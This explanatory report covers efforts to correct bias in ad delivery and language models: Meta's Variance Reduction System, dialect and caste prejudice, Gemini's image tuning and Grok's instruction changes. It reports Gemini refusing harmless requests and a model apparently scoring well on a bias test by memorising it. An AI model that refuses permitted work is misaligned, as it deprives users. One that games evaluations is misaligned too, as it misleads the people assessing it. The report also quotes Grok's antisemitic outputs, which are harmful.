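$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}.$$

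The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta usually sets the bid as well, within the advertiser's budget.

In an invented example, an advertiser bids $2 per click on an ad for a rental flat. Meta predicts a 3 per cent chance that one user will click and a 2 per cent chance that another will, and the quality score adds 0.01 in both cases. The ad is therefore worth 0.07 in the first auction and 0.05 in the second. If the best rival ad is worth 0.055 in both, the first user sees the ad for the flat and the second does not. A small difference in predicted interest between men and women can thus become a large difference in who sees the ad, even if the advertiser asked to reach both. Prices can have the same effect, because an ad with a small budget will go mostly to men if other advertisers compete harder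 for women.

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) showed that Facebook delivered job and housing ads to audiences skewed by sex and race, although the researchers had targeted all groups equally. The advertiser's budget and the ad's content each contributed significantly to the skew. The researchers ran pairs of ads at the same time, aimed at the same audience, such as an ad for hip-hop and an ad for music in general. Prices and the mix of people online affect both ads equally, so a difference between the audiences they reach must come from how the platform treats their content. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) explains this method in detail.

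Meta tells advertisers the sex, age and region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. Researchers get around this by using voter lists from states that record race, such as North Carolina. They upload a list of Black voters from one set of regions and White voters from another, then use Meta's regional figures to count how many people in each group saw the ad.

### Removing sensitive inputs left the skew in place

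Meta's first remedy followed a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group. Advertisers had been using Lookalike Audiences, a tool that takes a list of existing customers and finds users who resemble them. For housing, job and credit ads, Meta introduced a version called Special Ad Audiences, which left sensitive characteristics such as sex out of the matching. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sapiezynski and others later audited both tools and found that the demographic bias persisted.

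This is probably because people's other activity on the platform carries much of the same information. If a landlord's existing tenants are mostly White, users who behave like them online will be mostly White too. The tool also only decided who was eligible to see an ad, and the auction could then add its own skew.

The US Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing, and a court approved a settlement six days later. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the act allowed. More importantly, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case, Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and build a new system to reduce the disparities that its delivery algorithms caused.

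### The Variance Reduction System

Meta's engineers describe the new system in a paper by Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. For each housing ad, the Variance Reduction System (VRS) compares the people who could have seen the ad with the people who did. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, with heavier users counting for more. If $e_g$ is group $g$'s share of that audience and $d_g$ its share of the ad's impressions, meaning the times Meta has shown the ad, then

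$$\text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|.$$

In Meta's system, variance is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the distribution of impressions to match that of the eligible audience. This differs from the term's meaning in statistics. If women make up half the eligible audience but receive 60 per cent of the impressions, the variance is 10 per cent. Meta calculates it separately for sex, which users report themselves, and for estimated race, in four groups: Black, Hispanic, White and other.

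To protect privacy, Meta updates the counts in batches and adds random noise to each batch. The noise partly cancels as batches accumulate, so the measurement's relative error shrinks the longer an ad runs. Meta has not disclosed the batch size or the strength of the privacy guarantee, and Imana and colleagues complain that outsiders therefore cannot tell a real discrepancy from noise.

The system corrects the imbalance during the auction. A model called a controller determines whether to raise the bid, based on the direction of the ad's current imbalance for each group and a numerical summary of the user's activity that leaves out sex and race. One controller handles sex and another race, and the system raises the bid only if both select an increase. In the example of the flat, multiplying the bid by 1.2 for the second user lifts the ad's total value to 0.058, enough to beat its rival. The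 version that performed best also lowers bids for people in groups that have seen the ad too often.

Meta trained the controllers by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for actions with good results. The reward depended on whether a whole batch of raised bids had sent more impressions to groups that had received too few. The controllers learned which patterns of activity go with which group without receiving any individual's race. This works only because activity is a strong indicator of race and sex. Removing the sensitive inputs from Special Ad Audiences achieved little for the same reason.

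In a two-week live trial, the share of housing ads with a variance above 10 per cent fell by 76 per cent for sex and 54 per cent for race, compared with 92 and 68 per cent in simulation. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to the demands of running the system live and to a simulator that did not fully reproduce real auctions.

VRS takes new measurements for every ad, so it can detect imbalances that arise when users' behaviour changes and adjust bids in response. This is an advantage over Amsterdam's reweighting, which balanced old cases and then failed on new applicants. But the underlying predictions remain skewed, so VRS has to counteract them in auction after auction. If Meta turned VRS off, ad delivery would presumably become skewed again.

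### Estimating race from a surname and a postcode

Meta estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It combines US census figures on surnames and places. For a person with surname $s$ in postcode $z$, the probability of belonging to race $r$ is

$$P(r \mid s,z) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(z \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(z \mid r')}.$$

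Here $P(r \mid s)$ is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and $P(z \mid r)$ is the share of the group's members who live in that postcode.

In an invented case with only two groups, 40 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 per cent are White. A postcode is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its postcode figure gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so a resident with that surname has a 1.2/1.8, or 67 per cent, chance of being Black. If the postcode figures are reversed, a resident with the same surname has a 0.4/2.2, or 18 per cent, chance. Meta uses a cut-off of 50 per cent, so it would count the first resident as Black and the second as White. Even if the probabilities are exactly right, it will misclassify a third of people like the first and nearly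 a fifth of people like the second.

Such errors mix the groups and make a real gap look smaller. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann applied the method to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they knew. Of the people counted as Black at Meta's cut-off, 47 per cent were White and 3 per cent belonged to other groups. Of those counted as White, 14 per cent were Black. The table applies these rates, slightly rounded, to an ad that reaches 8 per cent of Black people and 12 per cent of everyone else.

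| | Counted as Black | Counted as White |
|---|---|---|
| People in the target audience | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actually Black | 500 | 140 |
| Not Black | 500 | 860 |
| Black people who see the ad | 40 | 11 |
| Others who see the ad | 60 | 103 |
| All who see the ad | 100 | 114 |

Correct records of race for 1,000 people in each group would show that the ad's audience was 80 Black people and 120 others, or 40 per cent Black, 10 points short of an even split. Estimated race makes the audience appear 47 per cent Black, so the 10-point gap looks like about 3 points.

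The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, errors in inferring race always make a real gap look smaller and never make one appear where none exists. In simulations with a target audience of 10,000, an auditor who ignored the errors missed true gaps of roughly 4 to 13 points that correct records would have revealed. To correct for this, the researchers measure the error rates on people whose race is known, then use those rates to adjust the estimated counts. Raising the cut-off to 70 per cent also helps, but it excludes people whose names and addresses only weakly indicate their race.

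The analysis covers outside audits that use pairs of ads, and error rates elsewhere in the country may differ from North Carolina's. But VRS uses the same cut-off, so an ad that meets its target when measured by estimated race could have a wider gap when measured by actual race.

### The targets and the official reviewer

In January 2023, the Justice Department announced that it had agreed targets with Meta for the share of housing ads whose variance must stay within 10 per cent and within 5 per cent. The final targets applied from the end of that year. Guidehouse, a consultancy, checked Meta's compliance every four months. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published in June, covers January to April, and its October report under the same title covers May to August. The table shows the results for ads with at least 300 impressions.

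| Share of ads within the limit | Target | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |

Meta also met the slightly higher targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. The narrowest margin was for race in early 2024. In that period, Meta left some ads out of the calculation because advertisers had marked them as both housing and another category. A software fault also made some samples of the eligible audience too small until mid-January. Guidehouse assessed the effect of each problem and concluded that Meta had still met the targets.

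Meta proposed and paid the auditor, Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the variance of each ad from totals that Meta supplied and got exactly the same results as Meta, which confirms the arithmetic but not the totals. It also tested parts of Meta's process on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the 50 per cent cut-off for race, but accepted the cut-off as standard practice. It ran no ads of its own and received no information about costs.

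The targets also give Meta considerable leeway because they count ads, not people, so an ad with a thousand impressions weighs as much as one with a million. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, a category for which Meta publishes data. If Meta exempted the largest 19 per cent of these ads, about the share that may exceed the 10 per cent limit for race, 79 per cent of all impressions would go uncorrected. They do not allege that Meta has done this, but the reviewer's published checks would not rule it out.

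### What outsiders measured in 2025

Imana and colleagues also tested VRS directly, using only the tools available to any advertiser. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and once without the label. Meta can reject housing ads that lack the label, so they used ads for other things whose delivery they expected to skew: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20. With six ads, three sets of audiences, and separate tests for race and sex, they had 36 pairs of runs to compare.

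VRS clearly worked on race. It cut the variance in all 18 race pairs from above 10 per cent to below it, and in 15 of them to below 5 per cent. There was less to correct for sex, because 15 of the 18 pairs were already below 5 per cent without VRS. The researchers took race from voter records rather than Meta's surname estimates, so their result is stronger evidence against hidden gaps than Guidehouse's reports.

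A weakness of the baseline is that it assumes the system works as intended on average. The researchers could not see the racial make-up of the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the VRS ads themselves. They checked this estimate against the number of uploaded voters whom Meta had matched to accounts. The matched audience was 43 per cent Black, and the audience that received the VRS ads was 42 per cent Black.

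With VRS on, the same budget reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 per cent. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the ad less. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, because the gap closes without anyone gaining. These effects may be larger than they would be for ordinary housing ads, since the researchers chose ads that were likely to need a lot of correction.

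They also tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 into four campaigns of $5 for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than VRS did, at a lower cost, so a balanced audience need not cost as much as it does under VRS. But splitting the budget requires sorting individuals by race before showing them any ads, whereas VRS needs only group totals. The researchers suggest that Meta could sort people by estimated race, but it would then misclassify some individuals, as the surname method does. It would also be allocating ads explicitly by race, with legal risks like those of separate thresholds in the hospital case.

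### After the settlement

Court oversight of Meta's ad delivery was due to run until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether the parties extended it, or whether Meta has kept VRS running on housing ads since then. The Fair Housing Act still applies, so Meta would risk another lawsuit by bringing the skew back, but only the settlement required the numerical targets and the reviewer's reports.

Job and credit ads, to which Meta voluntarily extended VRS in 2023, provide the best evidence of how it performs without binding targets. Imana and colleagues labelled the same hair-product ad as a housing, job or credit ad and compared the audiences. The audience was 43 to 44 per cent Black for the housing label and 55 to 60 per cent Black for the job and credit labels, close to the 60 to 65 per cent the ad reached with no correction. They tested only one ad, on three audiences, but the results suggest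 that having VRS in place does not ensure much correction unless someone also enforces a target. Anyone could check how housing ads have fared since June 2026 by repeating the 36 paired tests, which would cost about $1,440 in advertising.

### Does an equal audience mean equal opportunity?

Critics can object that VRS equalises the wrong thing. People differ in which homes they want and can afford, and if those preferences and budgets differ by group, balancing the audience moves ads from people who would have responded to people who will not. On this view, the lost reach is a sign that the correction wastes the advertiser's money and some users' chances of finding a home.

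Timmaraju and colleagues say that the kind of fairness VRS provides depends on what the advertiser's criteria represent. If meeting the criteria counts as being qualified, VRS provides equal opportunity, meaning that qualified people have the same chance of a good outcome whatever their group. If the criteria only roughly describe likely customers, it provides demographic parity, meaning equal rates for each group regardless of qualification. The second interpretation seems closer to the truth, because living within 15 miles of a flat doesn't show whether a person can pay the rent.

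A better reply is that the uncorrected system did not select for qualification either. It predicted clicks, which are about as loose a proxy for suitability as cost was for illness in the hospital score. In a 2021 study of job ads, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann found that differences in qualifications could not explain the skew in delivery. People who never see a housing ad also cannot decide whether the home would suit them. Equal exposure removes one obstacle to equal opportunity but does not guarantee it.

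The objection still has some force because the settlement measures exposure badly. As Imana and colleagues point out, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to a single woman has a variance of zero. Counting people reached instead of impressions would fix that. The baseline is harder to fix, because VRS matches the people who see an ad to the audience the advertiser asked for, so a landlord who advertises only around a mostly White suburb will still get a mostly White audience. The targets also don't count enquiries or tenancies, so Meta could meet all of them without any change in who gets the homes.

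## Dialect prejudice and Google's image generator: correcting general-purpose models

Meta had one measurable thing to correct, the make-up of each ad's audience, but the provider of a general-purpose model has no such single target. People use the same model to draft letters, sort job applications and make pictures, and the provider cannot list in advance every judgement about people that the model will influence. In practice, providers correct the problems that users or testers have noticed. Research on African American English suggests that such corrections can miss the same bias in a less obvious form, and the pictures that Google's Gemini produced in February 2024 show that a correction can also go much too far.

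### How a provider changes a finished model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge and many of its prejudices. Preference training comes later. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to their choices. If the reward model gives answers $A$ and $B$ the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers $A$ is

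$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. If raters consistently mark down racist answers, the model will produce fewer of them, but the method has much less effect in situations that the comparisons don't cover.

After release, the provider can do more preference training or fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Three other methods do not change the model. The provider can put hidden instructions, also called a system prompt, in front of every conversation. It can add a rewriting step that changes the user's request before it reaches the model, for instance by adding "of various ethnicities" to a request for a picture of doctors. It can also use an output filter to block certain results.

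In 2015 Google Photos, an app that sorts people's pictures, labelled a photograph of Black people as gorillas. Google responded with a blunt filter that blocked the label "gorilla" for years. The filter prevented the app from repeating that error, but it also stopped the app from finding pictures of gorillas, and blocking a word does not make software better at recognising people.

Providers rarely repeat the pretraining. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *RobustDebias*, describe removing bias at that stage as costly and impractical for large models. Unlike the hospital score's label, the model's label also has no obvious replacement, because it is simply the next word in the text and the prejudice is scattered throughout that text. Hidden instructions, however, can change a model's behaviour quickly without a full update, as Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI told Fortune (2025).

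All these methods can have side effects. A model uses the same internal weights for many tasks, so fine-tuning that improves one kind of answer can shift others, and a hidden instruction also applies to conversations its author did not anticipate. Even prompting a model to correct its own answers can make them worse. In *Self-Debias* (2026), doing this lowered the average score of a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 by 9.5 points on a set of bias, science and arithmetic tests.

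### One message in two dialects

African American English has its own consistent grammar, and more than 30 million people speak it. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models draw conclusions about people who write in the dialect. The method comes from sociolinguistics, where listeners hear two dialects and rate the speakers.

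One of their texts begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its Standard American English version begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model made various adjectives as the next word. For an adjective $x$ and $n$ pairs of texts, the association with African American English is

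$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{African American version of text } i)}{P(x \mid \text{standard version of text } i)}.$$

If "lazy" has a probability of 2 in 1,000 after one version and 1 in 1,000 after the other, that pair adds log 2, or 0.69, to the sum. A model that ignored dialect would score zero. Without ever mentioning race, the researchers used 2,019 tweets paired with standard translations, and 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect because people who speak differently often talk about different things.

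The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. For three of the models, the five adjectives most strongly tied to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which Americans had also chosen to describe African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked about African Americans openly, the leading adjectives were all positive, but they were all negative when dialect was the only clue.

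The models also tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Cook, soldier and guard were among the occupations most associated with the dialect, and professor, psychologist and economist among the least. In imaginary trials where a short text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models favoured conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 62.1 per cent for standard English. For defendants already guilty of first-degree murder, they favoured death over life in prison in 27.7 and 22.8 per cent of cases respectively. No court decides cases this way, so the figures don't predict real sentences. But the gap is hard to excuse, because a tweet about bad dreams, for example, is not evidence of a crime in any dialect.

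Hofmann and colleagues also tested the models on other dialects, including Appalachian English, and on text containing errors. They concluded that a general bias against departures from standard English could not adequately explain the results.

To see what preference training had done, the researchers compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5, which had it. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, the openly stated associations rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while the associations with dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change well within the range of chance. The gap between the two did widen, which the paper's summary attributes to preference training, but it widened because the open answers improved, not because the dialect effect clearly grew. OpenAI had also changed other things between the two models, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

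The researchers attribute this to common preference datasets containing no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The training may even increase the bias, since reward models also favour standard English, according to earlier work cited in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026).

### The dialect effect in newer models

All of those models are now out of date. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the broadest test of later ones. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg ran 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 35 short texts in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. The table shows the average change in the share of "yes" answers when a text was in African American English.

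| Question | Change in "yes" answers | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

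The largest gap, for "professional", is also the easiest to defend, because someone could argue that the word just means following office conventions, which are those of standard English. That defence doesn't work for intelligence, and it works poorly for hireability when the content is the same.

Törnberg also tested names, and all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly *more* hireable than people with White names, by 3 points on average. He suggests that developers have overcorrected the form of discrimination that outsiders check most often. An auditor who repeated the old experiment with Lakisha and Emily on these models would find a small advantage for Lakisha and could miss a dialect penalty about ten times as large.

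A sample of thirty-five texts written for the purpose is small and artificial. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) returned to the 2,019 real tweets and had three models rate each version from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The bias ran in the same direction, though many effects were small or moderate when a model was given one tweet at a time. The gaps generally grew when it was given both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52 per cent, but some other versions of Llama did not consistently show an increase. The effect of comparison matters for hiring, where software often ranks people against each other.

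Naming the dialect often made the bias worse in the side-by-side tests. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, likewise found more bias when they named the speakers' dialect than when they only showed a sample of it. Hofmann's team, by contrast, got favourable answers when they openly mentioned speakers' race rather than their dialect. The difference may arise because preference training covered race far more thoroughly than dialect.

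More positive wording is also weak evidence that a model's bias has been corrected. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that text generated by models still contained stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing, but expressed them in a more cheerful tone than texts by real people. Together, the later tests are strong evidence that the dialect effect persisted in models newer than those in which Hofmann and colleagues found it. The tests do not cover models released since the spring of 2026.

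### Gemini's false history

Google's image generator erred in the opposite direction. The company added it to Gemini, its chat app, in early February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users were soon sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that the app apparently refused to show white people. Google suspended the generation of all pictures of people on Thursday 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

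Google explained what went wrong the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), written by the senior vice president responsible. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because it has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

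Google reasonably wanted to show people of varied ethnicities when a user asked for something like "football players", which leaves ethnicity open. A request for German soldiers in 1943 doesn't mention ethnicity either, but the historical setting determines it. Adding variety whenever the user hasn't named an ethnicity therefore improves the first picture but makes the second inaccurate. A test that measured only variety would have scored the Black Nazi soldiers as a success. To catch the fault, Google needed to test requests where the correction should have changed nothing.

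Raghavan did not say whether "tuning" meant further training, a rewriting step or both, so outsiders cannot tell which part of the product failed. He also did not explain when or why the excessive caution developed.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures, more thorough evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail), according to a report carried by Michigan Public (2024). Google brought back pictures of people at the end of August 2024 with a new image model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying customers and in English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better test sets and red-teaming. The new version would not make pictures of children or identifiable individuals, according to Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people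 again*.

Google withdrew part of a flagship product for six months, which suggests that the fault was hard to fix. Better test sets and red-teaming don't show outsiders how often the new version distorts history or falls back on the narrow range of faces that Google had set out to correct.

### Grok's new instructions

A change to hidden instructions takes effect faster, and so do any mistakes in it. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users privately and replies in public on the social network X. Fortune reported that in early July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company was correcting what it saw as bias in Grok's sources.

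On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". That day xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

After its own investigation, the company instead attributed the posts to an update in code "upstream" of the bot, according to a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update had been active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying model. Engineers had removed parts of the system to see what changed (ablation) and traced the behaviour to three lines of instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. Under these instructions, Grok was to be blunt even if it offended the politically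 correct, reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and reply like a human.

None of the three mentions Jews or Hitler, and the last two look like ordinary advice on style. But in a conversation among extremists, a bot that matches the tone will sound like an extremist. The new instructions probably did set off the posts, as the statement said. Since the instructions contained no antisemitism, it must have come from what the model had learned or from what it was reading.

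Removing the lines entirely did not solve the problem either. In a later post, Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the new Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found a viral joke about the earlier episode and based its answer on that. xAI adjusted the instructions again.

### Does a correction remove bias or hide it?

The best evidence that later training can hide bias comes from models that differ only in that training. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Llama 3 70B with the same pretraining, only one of which had preference training and other safety tuning. Asked directly whether black goes with negative words, guilt or weapons, the untuned version gave biased answers 50 per cent of the time and the tuned one 8 per cent. When the researchers asked the models to pair the words "black" and "white" with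 words such as "revolver" and "wallet", the share of biased answers was 64 per cent for the untuned version and 91 per cent for the tuned one.

The researchers examined the internal workings of a smaller Llama 3 model and found that the tuned version tended to process "black" in the second test as a colour. They think this is why the word did not trigger the model's safeguards against racism. When they inserted the internal pattern for race, biased pairings fell from 97 to 71 per cent.

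But if the model took the words for colours, some of the pairings may have nothing to do with race, since many revolvers, for example, are black. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the biased share in the tuned model was 38.5 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. So the experiment is good evidence that safety tuning depends on recognising the subject, but weaker evidence that tuning made the model more racist. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found a less dramatic pattern in two small Llama models, where further training reduced open bias but left indirect bias roughly unchanged.

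Refusals can also make a model look fairer than it is. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI security vendor Enkrypt AI, tested seven models on sentences with a blank for a group's name. The models refused 13.6 per cent of the racial items with a negative description and 3.4 per cent of those with a positive one. When they answered, they nearly always chose the stereotype. The paper also makes a broader claim, that models resist stereotypes on open tests and repeat them on indirect ones, but its own numbers support this less well. GPT-5.4-mini chose the stereotype every time it answered an open question about who should get a job or resource, but only 57 per cent of the time when completing sentences.

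The case that bias can really be reduced rests mostly on changing a model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared average activations for texts about Black and White people, and about men and women, to find the direction in which each pair differed. If $u$ is that direction, with length 1, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups along it, they replace the activations $v$ with

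$$v' = v + (b - v \cdot u)\,u.$$

Suppose Black candidates average 3 along the race direction and White candidates average −1. The edit sets every candidate's value along that direction to 1 and changes nothing at right angles to it. The model can still use a candidate's experience, but has much less information about race.

The researchers tested the edit on hiring decisions. Instructions not to discriminate had worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent in favour of Black and female candidates. This bias was not visible in the models' written reasoning. With the edit, the gaps were usually under 1 per cent and always under 2.5 per cent. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at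 a historically Black college, and it had little effect on general ability in most of the models. The researchers had found the directions using a separate set of invented scenarios, so the method had not simply been fitted to the hiring test.

This is better evidence than a lower score on a familiar benchmark, which is most of the evidence that *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) gives for its method of training stereotypes out of a model. But it isn't evidence about dialect, which *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* does address. That paper gave six models the start of a tweet and measured whether they preferred a continuation in the same dialect. Adding a dialect direction to the activations improved the match about twice as much as the best of the alternatives, which included prompts and fine-tuning. However, the paper did not test whether a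 model that continues a tweet in the right dialect would still rate its writer as unemployable.

Kondapally and colleagues tried to correct judgements about the writer. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both the dialect and standard versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. The gap between the two versions' scores shrank for half the traits when the model scored one tweet at a time. When it scored the two side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight, including intelligence and politeness.

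Preference training and instructions have therefore mostly changed the answers people thought to check, while editing activations has reduced at least one kind of bias in conditions it was not fitted to. It is unclear how durable that reduction is. The edit has to run every time the model does, nobody in these studies followed a corrected model through later updates, and a correction made in English may not carry over to other languages. Editing activations also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model can only give it instructions, the method that failed in Karvonen and Marks's more realistic hiring tests.

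## Caste bias in chat models used in India

When a provider corrects a chat model's bias in English, the correction can fail abroad if the bias concerns a group the developers never tested for, or if people write in a language the correction did not cover. Both problems arise in India, which by December 2025 was ChatGPT's largest market, with 73 million daily users, as Nair, Talaviya and colleagues note in *RupeeBias* (2026).

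### What caste is and how a model can infer it

Caste is a hereditary system of social rank in South Asia. The classical scheme has four groups: Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers). Dalits, whom others used to call "untouchables", and Adivasi communities are outside and below these four groups. The groups divide further into many sub-castes, and most people marry within their own. *Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 survey in which about 5 per cent of marriages were inter-caste.

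Indian law makes untouchability a crime and provides affirmative action for the official categories of Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes, but discrimination persists in education and employment.

A model can pick up a person's caste without seeing the word "Dalit" or "Brahmin". Surnames often signal caste. Goyal and Agarwal suggest the trading Baniya caste, and Valmiki suggests communities forced into sanitation work. But names are imperfect proxies, and a common one like Kumar reveals little. Occupations are also clues, as are customs such as wearing the janeu, a sacred thread associated with Brahmins.

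### Why American tests miss caste

One of the most widely used bias tests for language models is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). It describes two people from different groups, asks which of them did something, and offers both people and "unknown" as answers. In the ambiguous version the text doesn't contain the answer, so "unknown" is correct. If $a$ is the share of "unknown" answers and $s$ is the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype, then

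$$\text{bias score} = (1-a)(2s-1).$$

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 ambiguous questions and picks the stereotyped person in 30 of the other 40. Its score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1, and one that always abstains scores 0.

BBQ's American categories include race, religion and age but not caste, so a model could get a bias score of 0 on all of them and still assume that the Dalit in a story is the cleaner. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues observe in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* that research on how models represent groups has focused on identities that matter in the Global North, such as race and gender.

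Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025) adapted the test for India as *BharatBBQ*. They removed questions about stereotypes that are uncommon there, such as that Jews are greedy, and dropped the categories based on race. They replaced an American shop with the Indian chain Big Bazaar, and added Pakistanis to the questions about terrorism. They had to write all 25 caste templates from scratch. The finished test covers eight languages (English, Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Odia and Assamese), with 49,108 examples in each, 3,864 of them about caste.

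Tomar and colleagues tested five model families, which generally showed more bias on the English part of the Indian test than on the original BBQ. A model from the Indian company Sarvam had bias scores near zero on BBQ's ambiguous questions but showed bias on the Indian ones. They suspect that the model had seen BBQ during training, in which case its low scores came partly from memorizing the test.

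### From sentence completions to indirect clues

In October 2025 MIT Technology Review published tests of OpenAI's models that brought caste bias to wide attention. The magazine asked GPT-5 to fill in the blank in 105 English sentences with either "Dalit" or "Brahmin". The model chose the stereotyped answer in 80, or 76 per cent, where random choice would give about half. It typically completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit" and sentences describing someone clever with "Brahmin".

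The older GPT-4o had declined to complete many of the most insulting sentences, whereas GPT-5 almost never refused. Users of the newer model therefore saw more stereotypes, though the older model did not necessarily have fewer, since a refusal can hide one. The magazine also tested Sora, OpenAI's video and image generator. Requests for "a Dalit job" produced dark-skinned men with brooms or in manholes, and some requests for "a Dalit behavior" produced dalmatians, possibly because of the similar spelling. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions about the results and pointed to its published material on Sora.

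Forcing a choice between two castes is artificial, because the model's only neutral option is to refuse. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models an "unknown" option and compared direct labels, such as "Brahmin", with indirect clues, such as mentioning that the person wears a janeu. The average bias score of the eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, rose from 0.05 with labels to 0.31 with clues. For caste it was 0.60, the highest of the six categories.

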